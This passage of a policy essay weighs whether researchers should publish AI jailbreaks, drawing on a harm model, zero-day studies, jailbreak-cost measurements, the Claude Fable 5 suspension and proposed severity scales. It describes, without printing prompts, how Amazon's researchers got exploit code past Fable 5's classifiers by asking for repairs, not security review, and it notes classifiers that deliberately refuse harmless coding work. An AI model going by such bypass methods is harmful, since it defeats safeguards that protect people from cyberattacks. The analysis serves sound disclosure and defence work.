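Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 900 can already carry out the attack. Each success does one unit of harm, and the expected total without publication is 40 units. Publishing the description gives each of the other 100 people a 2 per cent chance of success, which adds 2 units of harm, but it also prevents a quarter of the expected 40, or 10 units. Publishing the tool gives each of them a 30 per cent chance, which adds 30 units. It prevents 35 per cent of the expected 40, or 14 units, slightly more than the description does, because defenders can test their repairs with the tool.

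| | Description | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per new attacker (u) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Share of harm prevented (F) | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Benefit | 10 | 14 |
| Cost if 90% are already able | 2 | 30 |
| **Net result if 90% are already able** | **+8** | **−16** |
| Cost if 99% are already able | 0.2 | 3 |
| **Net result if 99% are already able** | **+9.8** | **+11** |

On the first assumption, the team should publish the description and keep the tool private. If the share of attackers who can already carry out the attack (c) is 99 per cent, only ten people could learn anything new, and publishing the tool becomes the better choice. Publishing the tool does more good than harm once c passes about 95.3 per cent, and it is better than publishing the description once c passes about 98.6 per cent. Two colleagues who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if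 one puts c at 95 per cent and the other at 99.

The table keeps H at 40 in both cases, which is a simplification, since a larger number of able attackers would probably do more harm. If harm rises in proportion to their number, H becomes 44 and the net results become 10.8 for the description and 12.4 for the tool, so the verdict still reverses.

Nobody can measure the share of able attackers to within a few percentage points, so the size of the loss from a wrong guess matters too. If the team publishes only the description and 99 per cent of attackers turn out to be able, it gives up 1.2 units of benefit. If it publishes the tool and only 90 per cent are able, it is 24 units worse off than with the description. Releasing the tool also can't be undone, while a team that has published only the description can still release the tool later. With these numbers, uncertainty favours starting with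 the description.

### What the model leaves out

The model compares publication with silence, but a researcher can also tell the developer privately. Suppose a private report would prevent 8 of the 10 units of harm that the description prevents. Publishing the description then adds only 2 units of benefit and causes 2 units of harm, so it is no better than the private report. This is usually the relevant comparison for a jailbreak in a single company's product. Publication adds more benefit when many companies share the weakness, or when the developer would ignore a private report.

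The model also assumes that people who can already carry out the attack gain nothing from publication. But a tool may let them attack faster or more often, so the model understates the harm from automation. On the other hand, a good fix will stop some of the newly equipped attackers as well. The model accounts for this correctly only if u is their chance of success after the developer has responded, which depends on how long the response takes.

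Averaging the possible harms of a release can obscure a small chance of catastrophe. If a jailbreak mostly produces embarrassing text but has a tiny chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, that chance may account for most of the expected harm, and it's the part researchers can estimate least well. The total also doesn't show who is harmed. A release that spares a company's paying customers but endangers strangers can show a net benefit, and researchers who follow the *Menlo* principle of justice should question that sort of result.

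A published idea may later lead other people to write the tool that its author withheld, or it may inspire a better defence years afterwards. The model leaves out both effects, as well as the public's interest in knowing whether a company's assurances are true. It is still useful for identifying which estimates a disagreement depends on, and researchers have some evidence about several of them.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

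In a study published in 2012 and summarised in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before its public disclosure. They started from lists of known flaws, identified the malicious files that exploited them, and searched records from 11 million Windows computers running Symantec's security products to see when each file had first appeared.

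The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to a hundred-thousandfold.

This is strong evidence against assuming that c is high just because somebody is already exploiting a flaw. A few attackers had the knowledge for most of a year, and many more started using it once it was public. Attackers also moved quickly on flaws they had not exploited before disclosure. Of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers later exploited, 42 per cent appeared in attacks within 30 days.

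The size of the increase calls for caution because Bilge and Dumitras counted distinct malicious files, and criminals often repackage one program many times. The researchers doubted that repackaging could explain the whole rise, but the number of victims may not have grown as fast as the number of files. Their sample also included only flaws that attackers had already chosen to use, with no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Disclosure often comes with a patch, and attackers can locate the flaw from the patch itself.

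Publication also has benefits that these counts don't measure. Bilge and Dumitras report that vendors prioritize flaws that are public or about to become public. Disclosure also makes selling secret flaws less profitable, because buyers sometimes pay for an exploit in instalments that stop if the vendor issues a patch. Bilge and Dumitras said that determining whether disclosure does more harm than good would require other measurements, such as how quickly people install patches after an announcement.

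More recent figures come mainly from companies that sell security services. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, citing the firm VulnCheck, reports that 29 per cent of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published, up from 24 per cent in 2024. Publication can't have helped the first attackers in those cases. For the other 71 per cent, the first evidence came after publication, although some of those flaws may have been exploited earlier without being noticed.

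Evidence on the separate effect of publishing exploit code is thinner. DeepStrike's *Zero Day Exploit Statistics 2025* describes a Linux flaw called Copy Fail, which had a patch in April 2026. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to the official list of exploited flaws, days after exploit code became public. The timing suggests that attackers used the code, but they could have worked from the patch. A better test would compare many flaws of similar severity, some with public exploit code and some without.

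### AI-discovered flaws and the supply of patches

AI has begun to weaken the assumptions that made disclosing software flaws look safe. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic made available only to selected organisations, found thousands of previously unknown flaws. More than 99 per cent of them had no patch when the project became public, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Maintainers cannot write thousands of patches at once, so publishing any one flaw may prevent a smaller share of the harm, at least until they catch up.

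The same models may also increase the number of able attackers. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anybody can use. Flaws are easier to find once somebody has announced them, so this doesn't show that those models would have found them unaided. But it suggests that keeping a flaw or a powerful model secret delays attackers for less time than it used to.

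### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The most direct evidence on how easily attackers could find a jailbreak themselves comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a paper from FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley. The team tested leading models with combinations of jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The team tried these on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in one of these domains.

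The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. For cyberattacks alone, the cost per jailbreak for Grok was $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Neither the random search nor the expert found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that finding one for either model by the same method, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200.

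These estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which most attackers don't, so they're better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound for a search that found nothing, so the true cost could be far higher. A different kind of search might be cheaper, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses.

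The test also measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers would have worked. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were relevant and practical but did not directly assess their accuracy. Their scoring program was cautious, and in biology it missed a third of the answers that human reviewers marked as successful jailbreaks. The study is therefore informative about c, the share of people who could already jailbreak a model, but much less informative about u or h.

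The results suggest that the risk of publishing a jailbreak depends on which model it targets. Anyone with moderate skill can probably build one for Grok or Gemini from public material, so another published example helps attackers little. It also helps defenders little, unless the publicity persuades the company to act. A universal jailbreak for one of the two stronger models would be rare, and publishing it in full could let many more people use it.

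Attackers can switch models, so a jailbreak for a strongly protected model helps them less if a weakly protected one gives equally useful answers. It helps them more once the weaker model's developer improves its safeguards. If researchers publish freely because attackers have alternatives, their papers may become more dangerous when those alternatives disappear. Because an author can't assume that other models will stay easy to break, it is useful to ask which decision the whole field should adopt.

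Skill still makes a difference. About 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with about 6 per cent of the random ones. For Gemini the proportions were 46 and 2 per cent. The two methods did well and badly in the same areas, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more reliably. A published list of the combinations that worked would pass much of the expert's experience on to people who lack it.

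Timm and colleagues expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of published prompts, so they adapted the techniques instead of copying the prompts. The general mechanism still worked in new prompts. In the invented example, the description's 2 per cent chance of success could therefore rise if attackers obtained software like FAR.AI's.

### Fixes that exist but haven't spread

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist. Other developers already use those defences in their products. In the framework's terms, a solution is available and the obstacle is that some companies haven't adopted it. Another technical paper on these weaknesses would do little to change that, but a public ranking might, because customers and regulators can read it.

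The ranking also creates an attention hazard, since criminals can use it to choose which model to try first. FAR.AI reduced the risk by leaving working details out of the public report and sending the companies an unredacted version before publication. Governments, developers and established researchers can ask for the full text. The ranking probably saves attackers less effort than it saves customers, because an attacker could find weak models by trying a few, while a customer would have no easy way to compare them.

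Sustained work appears to make jailbreaks harder to find. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, that testers had broken every system they examined, but that the time required had risen for some models from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. He credited engineering investment and found little relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Seven hours won't stop a determined attacker, but it will discourage most casual ones. Progress can also be uneven within one company. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other domains the newer model was as weak as the old one or weaker.

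### What is known about real offenders

To complete the estimate, researchers would need to know where offenders get their methods. Timm and colleagues give several examples of people using AI models to plan or carry out attacks. They cite the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, a lawsuit in Florida alleging that ChatGPT assisted mass shooters, research on the terrorist group Boko Haram's use of AI, and an espionage campaign that Anthropic says it disrupted.

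These cases make it hard to argue that misuse is hypothetical, but they are weak evidence about the effects of publication. Timm and colleagues cite them to show that people misuse models, but don't trace any of the methods to a research paper. Some offenders may not need a jailbreak, because a model will answer many questions that look harmless one at a time. Others may learn a jailbreak from a forum or find one by trial and error. Each possibility implies a different value for c.

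Developers are in the best position to find out whether publishing a jailbreak leads to more attacks, because they have the logs. A company could check whether attempts resembling a published jailbreak became more common after the paper appeared, and whether they came from new accounts or from people who had already been trying. This would be the closest AI equivalent to Bilge and Dumitras's measurements, though it would miss anyone running a model on their own computer.

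### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets people download its weights and run it themselves. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* points out that users can control such a model without a frontier company monitoring them. It gives the example of Kimi K3, which a researcher has already used to find new software flaws.

The developer can't recall copies of such a model, so a jailbreak for it can keep working indefinitely. If half of the expected harm in the invented example comes from copies that no fix can reach, publication prevents only half as much harm, and the net result falls from +8 to +3 for the description and from −16 to −23 for the tool. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because attackers can use a published method against an old copy for as long as they like, but the calculation includes the harm only once.

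Someone who has a model's weights can often train it not to refuse, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. Others can download an already altered version. A published jailbreak therefore mostly helps people who can run the original model but can't modify it or find a modified copy, and there are fewer of them as altered versions spread.

Publication can help defenders even though open-weight models cannot be recalled once released. Many businesses build services on these models and can add their own filters if they know what to look for. The developer can strengthen the next model before releasing it. Both need to understand the class of weakness more than they need a tool that exploits it, so a description provides most of the benefit.

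Open-weight models also affect decisions about publishing jailbreaks for closed ones. If a downloadable model can give an attacker the same help, a jailbreak for a company's hosted model adds little. How much it adds depends on how much more the closed model can do, which changes with each release. A jailbreak that looks harmless because an open model is just as capable may become useful to attackers if it still works after the company upgrades its own model. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights faces the same problem earlier, because people may discover jailbreaks years after it is too late to withhold the model.

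## Grading severity and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a single jailbreak, which Anthropic said gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure its severity. AI companies have since drafted two scales for grading jailbreaks, but on either scale this jailbreak's grade would vary widely depending on whose account the grader believed.

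### From release to redeployment

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but that Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, and calls these extra refusals the safety margin.

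Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, then found a way past the classifiers. Amazon called officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, according to Feedbagel's news summary *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*. A person close to the White House told the news site Semafor that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration about the jailbreak. Amazon did not confirm the details. In the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) wrote that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 and when it first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond before officials got involved.

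David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on 13 June that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that Amodei refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request.

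Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model.

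On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

### What Amazon found and who read it

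Amazon's paper circulated privately. The most detailed public account of it comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had sent her a copy and asked for her opinion. She co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

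According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers took open-source programs with publicly recorded flaws and added new code containing flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review this material for security problems but would repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and denied that it was a bypass. Kahn explains the opposing concern that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

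Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centred on such proofs of concept. Moussouris's test scripts and Amazon's proofs of concept may be partly the same, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop. If so, the two sides disagreed more about what to call the code than about what the model had done.

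Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn counted about 100 signatories, and Axios later counted nearly 150. Stamos had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. But Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed had not yet read the paper. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought of AI models in general, but much weaker evidence about Amazon's finding.

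The government's evidence is harder still to assess. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, though it was evidently not certain. The number of findings is also unclear. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, while *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to researchers at Amazon and several other companies.

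A short case study could have settled some of this without giving attackers much, by listing the model versions, the kinds of flaw, the number of attempts and the results from other models. The method became public even though the paper stayed private. Anthropic described the request in general terms on the evening of the order, and within days Moussouris had quoted it and Fortune had put it in a headline. The public still could not check the evidence about what the request achieved.

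### Whether the jailbreak was serious

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same work without a jailbreak. It gave less capable models the tasks from Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the report's single exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

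Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Moussouris and Stamos support its conclusion, though neither is reported to have repeated the tests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI's agreement would be valuable support, but this account of it comes from Anthropic.

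The comparison also doesn't show that the models would do equally well on harder code. The flaws in Amazon's test were already known or deliberately planted, and Anthropic called the ones it saw minor and relatively simple. Given the same request, Fable 5 might have found flaws in more difficult code that the other models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the published accounts don't report a test on such code.

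Sacks argued that the safeguards were the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, so a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be anything but serious. Anthropic's own claims support his argument, since the company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official who believed this, and then heard that a trusted company had got past the safeguards within days, had reason to worry about what else might get through.

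But his argument depends on the bypass having reached the dangerous capabilities, and the public descriptions of Amazon's paper don't show that it did. Kahn, working from Moussouris's account, concluded that the bypass had not unlocked Mythos's most powerful abilities, such as chaining several flaws into a complete attack. The open letter went further and denied that Mythos-class models were uniquely good at finding flaws, which contradicts both Anthropic's description of its product and the government's fears.

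The response also looks inconsistent with the treatment of other models. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April after six hours of testing, yet GPT-5.5 was still widely available in June. A government could argue that a minor vulnerability in a stronger model may be more dangerous than a major one in a weaker model, but it would need to show what the minor vulnerability made possible.

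Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Based on the new classifier, she seems to have been too pessimistic about blocking the specific technique, but right about the harm to defenders. Anthropic publicly lists fixing simple flaws as a benign cybersecurity use, so some of the new refusals affect work that the company wants to allow.

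Severity may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's source said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said the officials never raised this in talks about the jailbreak. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports complaints that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without explicit approval under a recent executive order. If these concerns influenced the decision, an agreed severity grade would have clarified the dispute but might not have prevented the suspension.

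### Two proposed scales

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The grades run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each grade to be several times more serious than the one below.

A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores. Capability gain, which Anthropic also calls uplift, is how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and prompting skill a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak.

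Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. To score the maximum of 4, a jailbreak must produce expert-level output or significantly speed up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score because attackers then need expertise to pick out the answers that work. This is sensible, since the scoring programs that Wu and colleagues tested often mistook useless answers for successful jailbreaks.

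The sum sets a minimum grade that judges can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak had already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if the jailbreak became more dangerous when combined with another. The draft therefore does more to prevent grades that are too low than grades that are too high.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also covers cybersecurity and has four similar measures, Kumari writes in *Explained*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware.

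The Forum scores each measure from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope represent severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery represent likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. A zero means that the jailbreak should be handled under a company's ordinary policies and security ratings rather than ignored.

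| Measure | Draft CJS scale | Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | 0: nothing beyond existing tools. 3: close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | 0: works on a single vulnerability | 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
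| Effort to use | Higher when the user needs less skill and the model does more | 0: an expert must steer it. 3: a novice can automate an attack |
| Effort to find | 0: months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter. Full score: public, or almost as easy to get | 0: heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

### Scoring Amazon's finding twice

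The scores below are illustrative. They apply the Forum's framework to the jailbreak as it stood when Amazon reported it, first on Anthropic's account of the facts and then on the government's.

| | Anthropic's facts | Government's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 2 |
| **Total out of 12** | **4** | **9** |
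| **Probable result** | Ordinary handling | High or critical |

If Anthropic's account is correct, other models could do everything the jailbreak achieved, so it scores zero for gain. It scores slightly above zero for scope because the request worked on different pieces of code, though it produced only one kind of help. If the government's account is correct, the jailbreak gave access to Mythos without its safeguards. Both scores would be 3, since an unrestricted Mythos could carry out quite different kinds of attack.

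The other two scores are the same in both columns, so the two sides could agree on them and still be five points apart. Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to produce their scripts, which suggests a low score for deployment. The request took little effort to try and required no special access, but nobody had published it, so discovery gets a 2.

The draft CJS scale similarly gives different grades depending on whose account is used. If Anthropic's is correct, the jailbreak adds no capability, so the grader stops there and records CJS-0. If the government's is correct, the jailbreak gets the maximum score for capability gain and a high score for breadth, which would probably make it CJS-3 or CJS-4. If Moussouris was right that nobody could fix the behaviour, graders could also raise the grade for lack of a remedy. That would make sense for a dangerous jailbreak, but it would be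 odd for one that gives attackers nothing.

The scales don't resolve the disagreement, but they show that it depends on whether the same request would lead Fable 5 to find flaws that other models miss. A grader could test this by giving it code that contains such flaws. If Fable 5 doesn't find them, Anthropic's score of zero is about right. If it does, the narrowness of the jailbreak is much less reassuring, because an attacker who wants to break into software may need only one kind of help.

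### How the same output changes grade

Anthropic illustrates how time affects a jailbreak's grade with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Two of its imagined cases take place that month and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to it would have given attackers something new, so it gets a more severe grade. In the third case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new and is graded CJS-0.

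The model's output is essentially the same in all three cases, and only the alternatives have changed. Shevlane and Dafoe reason the same way when they ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. A grade therefore needs a date, a model version and a list of the tools used for comparison. A jailbreak's "critical" rating may be wrong two years later even if every measurement in the study was accurate.

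Grades can also rise, for instance if a jailbreak still works after the developer upgrades the model. The technique also has to be graded separately from any one output. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today is harmless if it can find only famous flaws, but not if it can also find unknown ones. An author who wants to publish an old jailbreak because its known results are out of date should first test it on something new.

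A moving baseline also hides changes in the overall danger. Suppose every major model can write effective malware next year. A jailbreak that extracts malware from one of them will then score zero, even though attackers are better equipped than before. The score correctly shows that fixing this one jailbreak won't help much, but someone still has to ask whether so many models should be able to write malware.

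### Choosing the baseline

Anthropic chose the comparison models in the Fable 5 dispute, and five of the eight that reproduced the exploit were its own. A company can't fairly excuse a flaw in its new model by pointing out that its older models have the same flaw. Kimi K2.7 is a more convincing comparison because neither Anthropic nor the US government controls it, so restricting Fable 5 would not have taken the ability to reproduce the exploit away from anyone.

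It is also unclear whether the baseline should include jailbroken rival models. Suppose one jailbreak works on four companies' models. If each company counts the other three models as existing tools, each can report no gain, even though fixing all four would deprive attackers of something useful. Researchers make the same mistake when each publishes because a rival would do so anyway. Graders could avoid it by excluding from the baseline any model that the same jailbreak affects.

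An earlier scale from 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems, treats a widespread jailbreak as worse. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the formula is

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of vendors affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works, and F is the fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80 per cent scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula doesn't account for whether the output would help an attacker who already has a search engine, but it does reflect how many companies need to act, which neither of the newer scales measures directly.

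The baseline also depends on which attackers the grader considers. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic. The gain is zero if the result is no better than what an attacker could buy on the black market, but an angry teenager may not know where to buy such a service, even though an experienced criminal would. The draft CJS scale has a related gap. It reserves its top capability-gain score for jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, so a jailbreak that made thousands of novices moderately competent could score lower and still do more harm.

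### Who should do the grading

Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide how quickly it responds, and promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. If it also assigns the grade, it determines its own obligations. A low grade saves work and embarrassment, and after June 2026 a company may also fear that a high one will lead the government to withdraw its product. Under the draft, the argument Anthropic relied on in June, that other tools could do the same, becomes decisive. It's a good argument, but the company that benefits from it shouldn't be the only one to judge whether it applies.

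Involving other companies in the draft helps somewhat, because rivals may be more willing than Anthropic to call a jailbreak of its models serious. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, is among the partners working on it. But all of these companies sell or host AI models, so they share an interest in a standard under which few jailbreaks justify a recall. People who find jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade brings them more attention and perhaps a larger reward.

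CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and assess it on four axes. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match the breadth, gain and discoverability of the other scales. The fourth, depth, records whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out on its own. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works in an extended task can do far more damage. The government's response would depend on the assessment and could range from a simple patch to identity checks or the loss of public access.

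A government body could reproduce a jailbreak on several companies' models, which would largely solve the baseline problem. But the same proposal would have the two agencies authorise public disclosure, giving the state a veto that many independent researchers would reject. The NSA may also sometimes want to keep a useful flaw to itself. The June dispute raises further doubts about the government's impartiality. Moussouris's politics had no bearing on whether Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, but Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting her.

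Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposed scale with three established systems from software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, another estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and a third recommends what an organisation should do about it. Vendors and public databases sometimes publish different CVSS scores for the same flaw, and readers can see both.

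Jailbreak grading could work the same way. The developer would grade the jailbreak first, because it can do so fastest, and the finder would publish a separate grade with the scores for each axis and the tools used for comparison. An outside body would need to step in only when the two grades differed widely, as they did over Fable 5. That body could be CAISI or a research group, as long as it could test several companies' models and had no power to stop publication.

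### Whether publication raises the grade

Publishing a jailbreak raises its score for discovery on both scales. This is reasonable if the grade is meant to reflect current danger, but it is awkward for researchers. A developer may treat a secret jailbreak as less urgent because few people can obtain it, and the finder can then increase the urgency by publishing. The rise in the grade therefore quantifies the threat of publication, which Schneier valued.

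The draft CJS scale handles secrecy badly in one respect. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public. Amazon's finding arguably met both descriptions. SecurityBrief UK mentions an intermediate level for techniques that ordinary red-teaming would uncover, which may be the fairest choice. The Forum's zero depends on how hard the jailbreak is to find, so confidentiality lowers the score less when anyone could stumble on it.

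The score also depends on what the researcher releases. For example, a universal jailbreak for a well-protected model might get 3 points each for gain and scope on the Forum's framework. If it takes skill to use and nobody else could easily find it, it would get 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, for a total of 7. A case study that describes the weakness without the prompts might raise discovery to 1, for a total of 8. Publishing the prompts would raise discovery to 3 and perhaps deployment to 2, for a total of 11. Releasing an attack tool that a novice could run would bring the total to 12.

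An author can use these differences to compare forms of release, but the totals understate how much the choice matters. The simple model of harm multiplies the number of new attackers by their chance of success, so a jailbreak that nobody else can obtain or use adds no harm. A scale that adds its scores gives the same jailbreak 7 of the 12 points while it is secret. That score helps a developer decide what to fix first, since the secret may not last. But an author who reads the 7 as harm already done, and publication as a small addition, will badly underestimate the effect of releasing the prompts.

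## Reporting a flaw before publishing it

The imagined university team wants to report its universal jailbreak, which a few quick trials suggest also works on two rival chatbots. The steps are much the same as for a software flaw, but some companies don't accept jailbreak reports, and others accept them only from people who agree not to publish without permission.

### Deciding what kind of flaw it is

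The team could follow a procedure published by Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Version 1.0 of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Transluce generally gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities and decides case by case whether to give notice of behavioural flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw has to be reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to exploit it for real help in doing concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Most conventional security bugs qualify. Transluce includes only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, those that concern dangers such as offensive hacking or biological weapons or are broad enough to be used for them. It gives universal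 jailbreaks as an example, so the team's finding counts as a security vulnerability.

The condition about a fix suits universal jailbreaks poorly, because their fixes are often only partial. Read strictly, it would mean that developers get no advance notice of the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix. Waiting can still help, because a developer can usually do something, as Anthropic did when it trained a classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The team should therefore treat even a partial fix as a reason to tell the developer first.

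For most of its findings about models' behaviour and safeguards, Transluce decides whether to warn the developer by considering whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public. Its examples of such findings include sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, extremism, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors.

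A chatbot that encourages users' delusions shows why these flaws get different treatment. Criminals gain almost nothing from learning about the flaw, but a parent who hears about it can choose another product the same day. Two months of silence would mainly protect the company's sales. The same reasoning can support advance notice for other behavioural flaws. If a chatbot could be led to coach an adult in grooming a child, early publication would help offenders, so Transluce would have good reason to tell the developer first.

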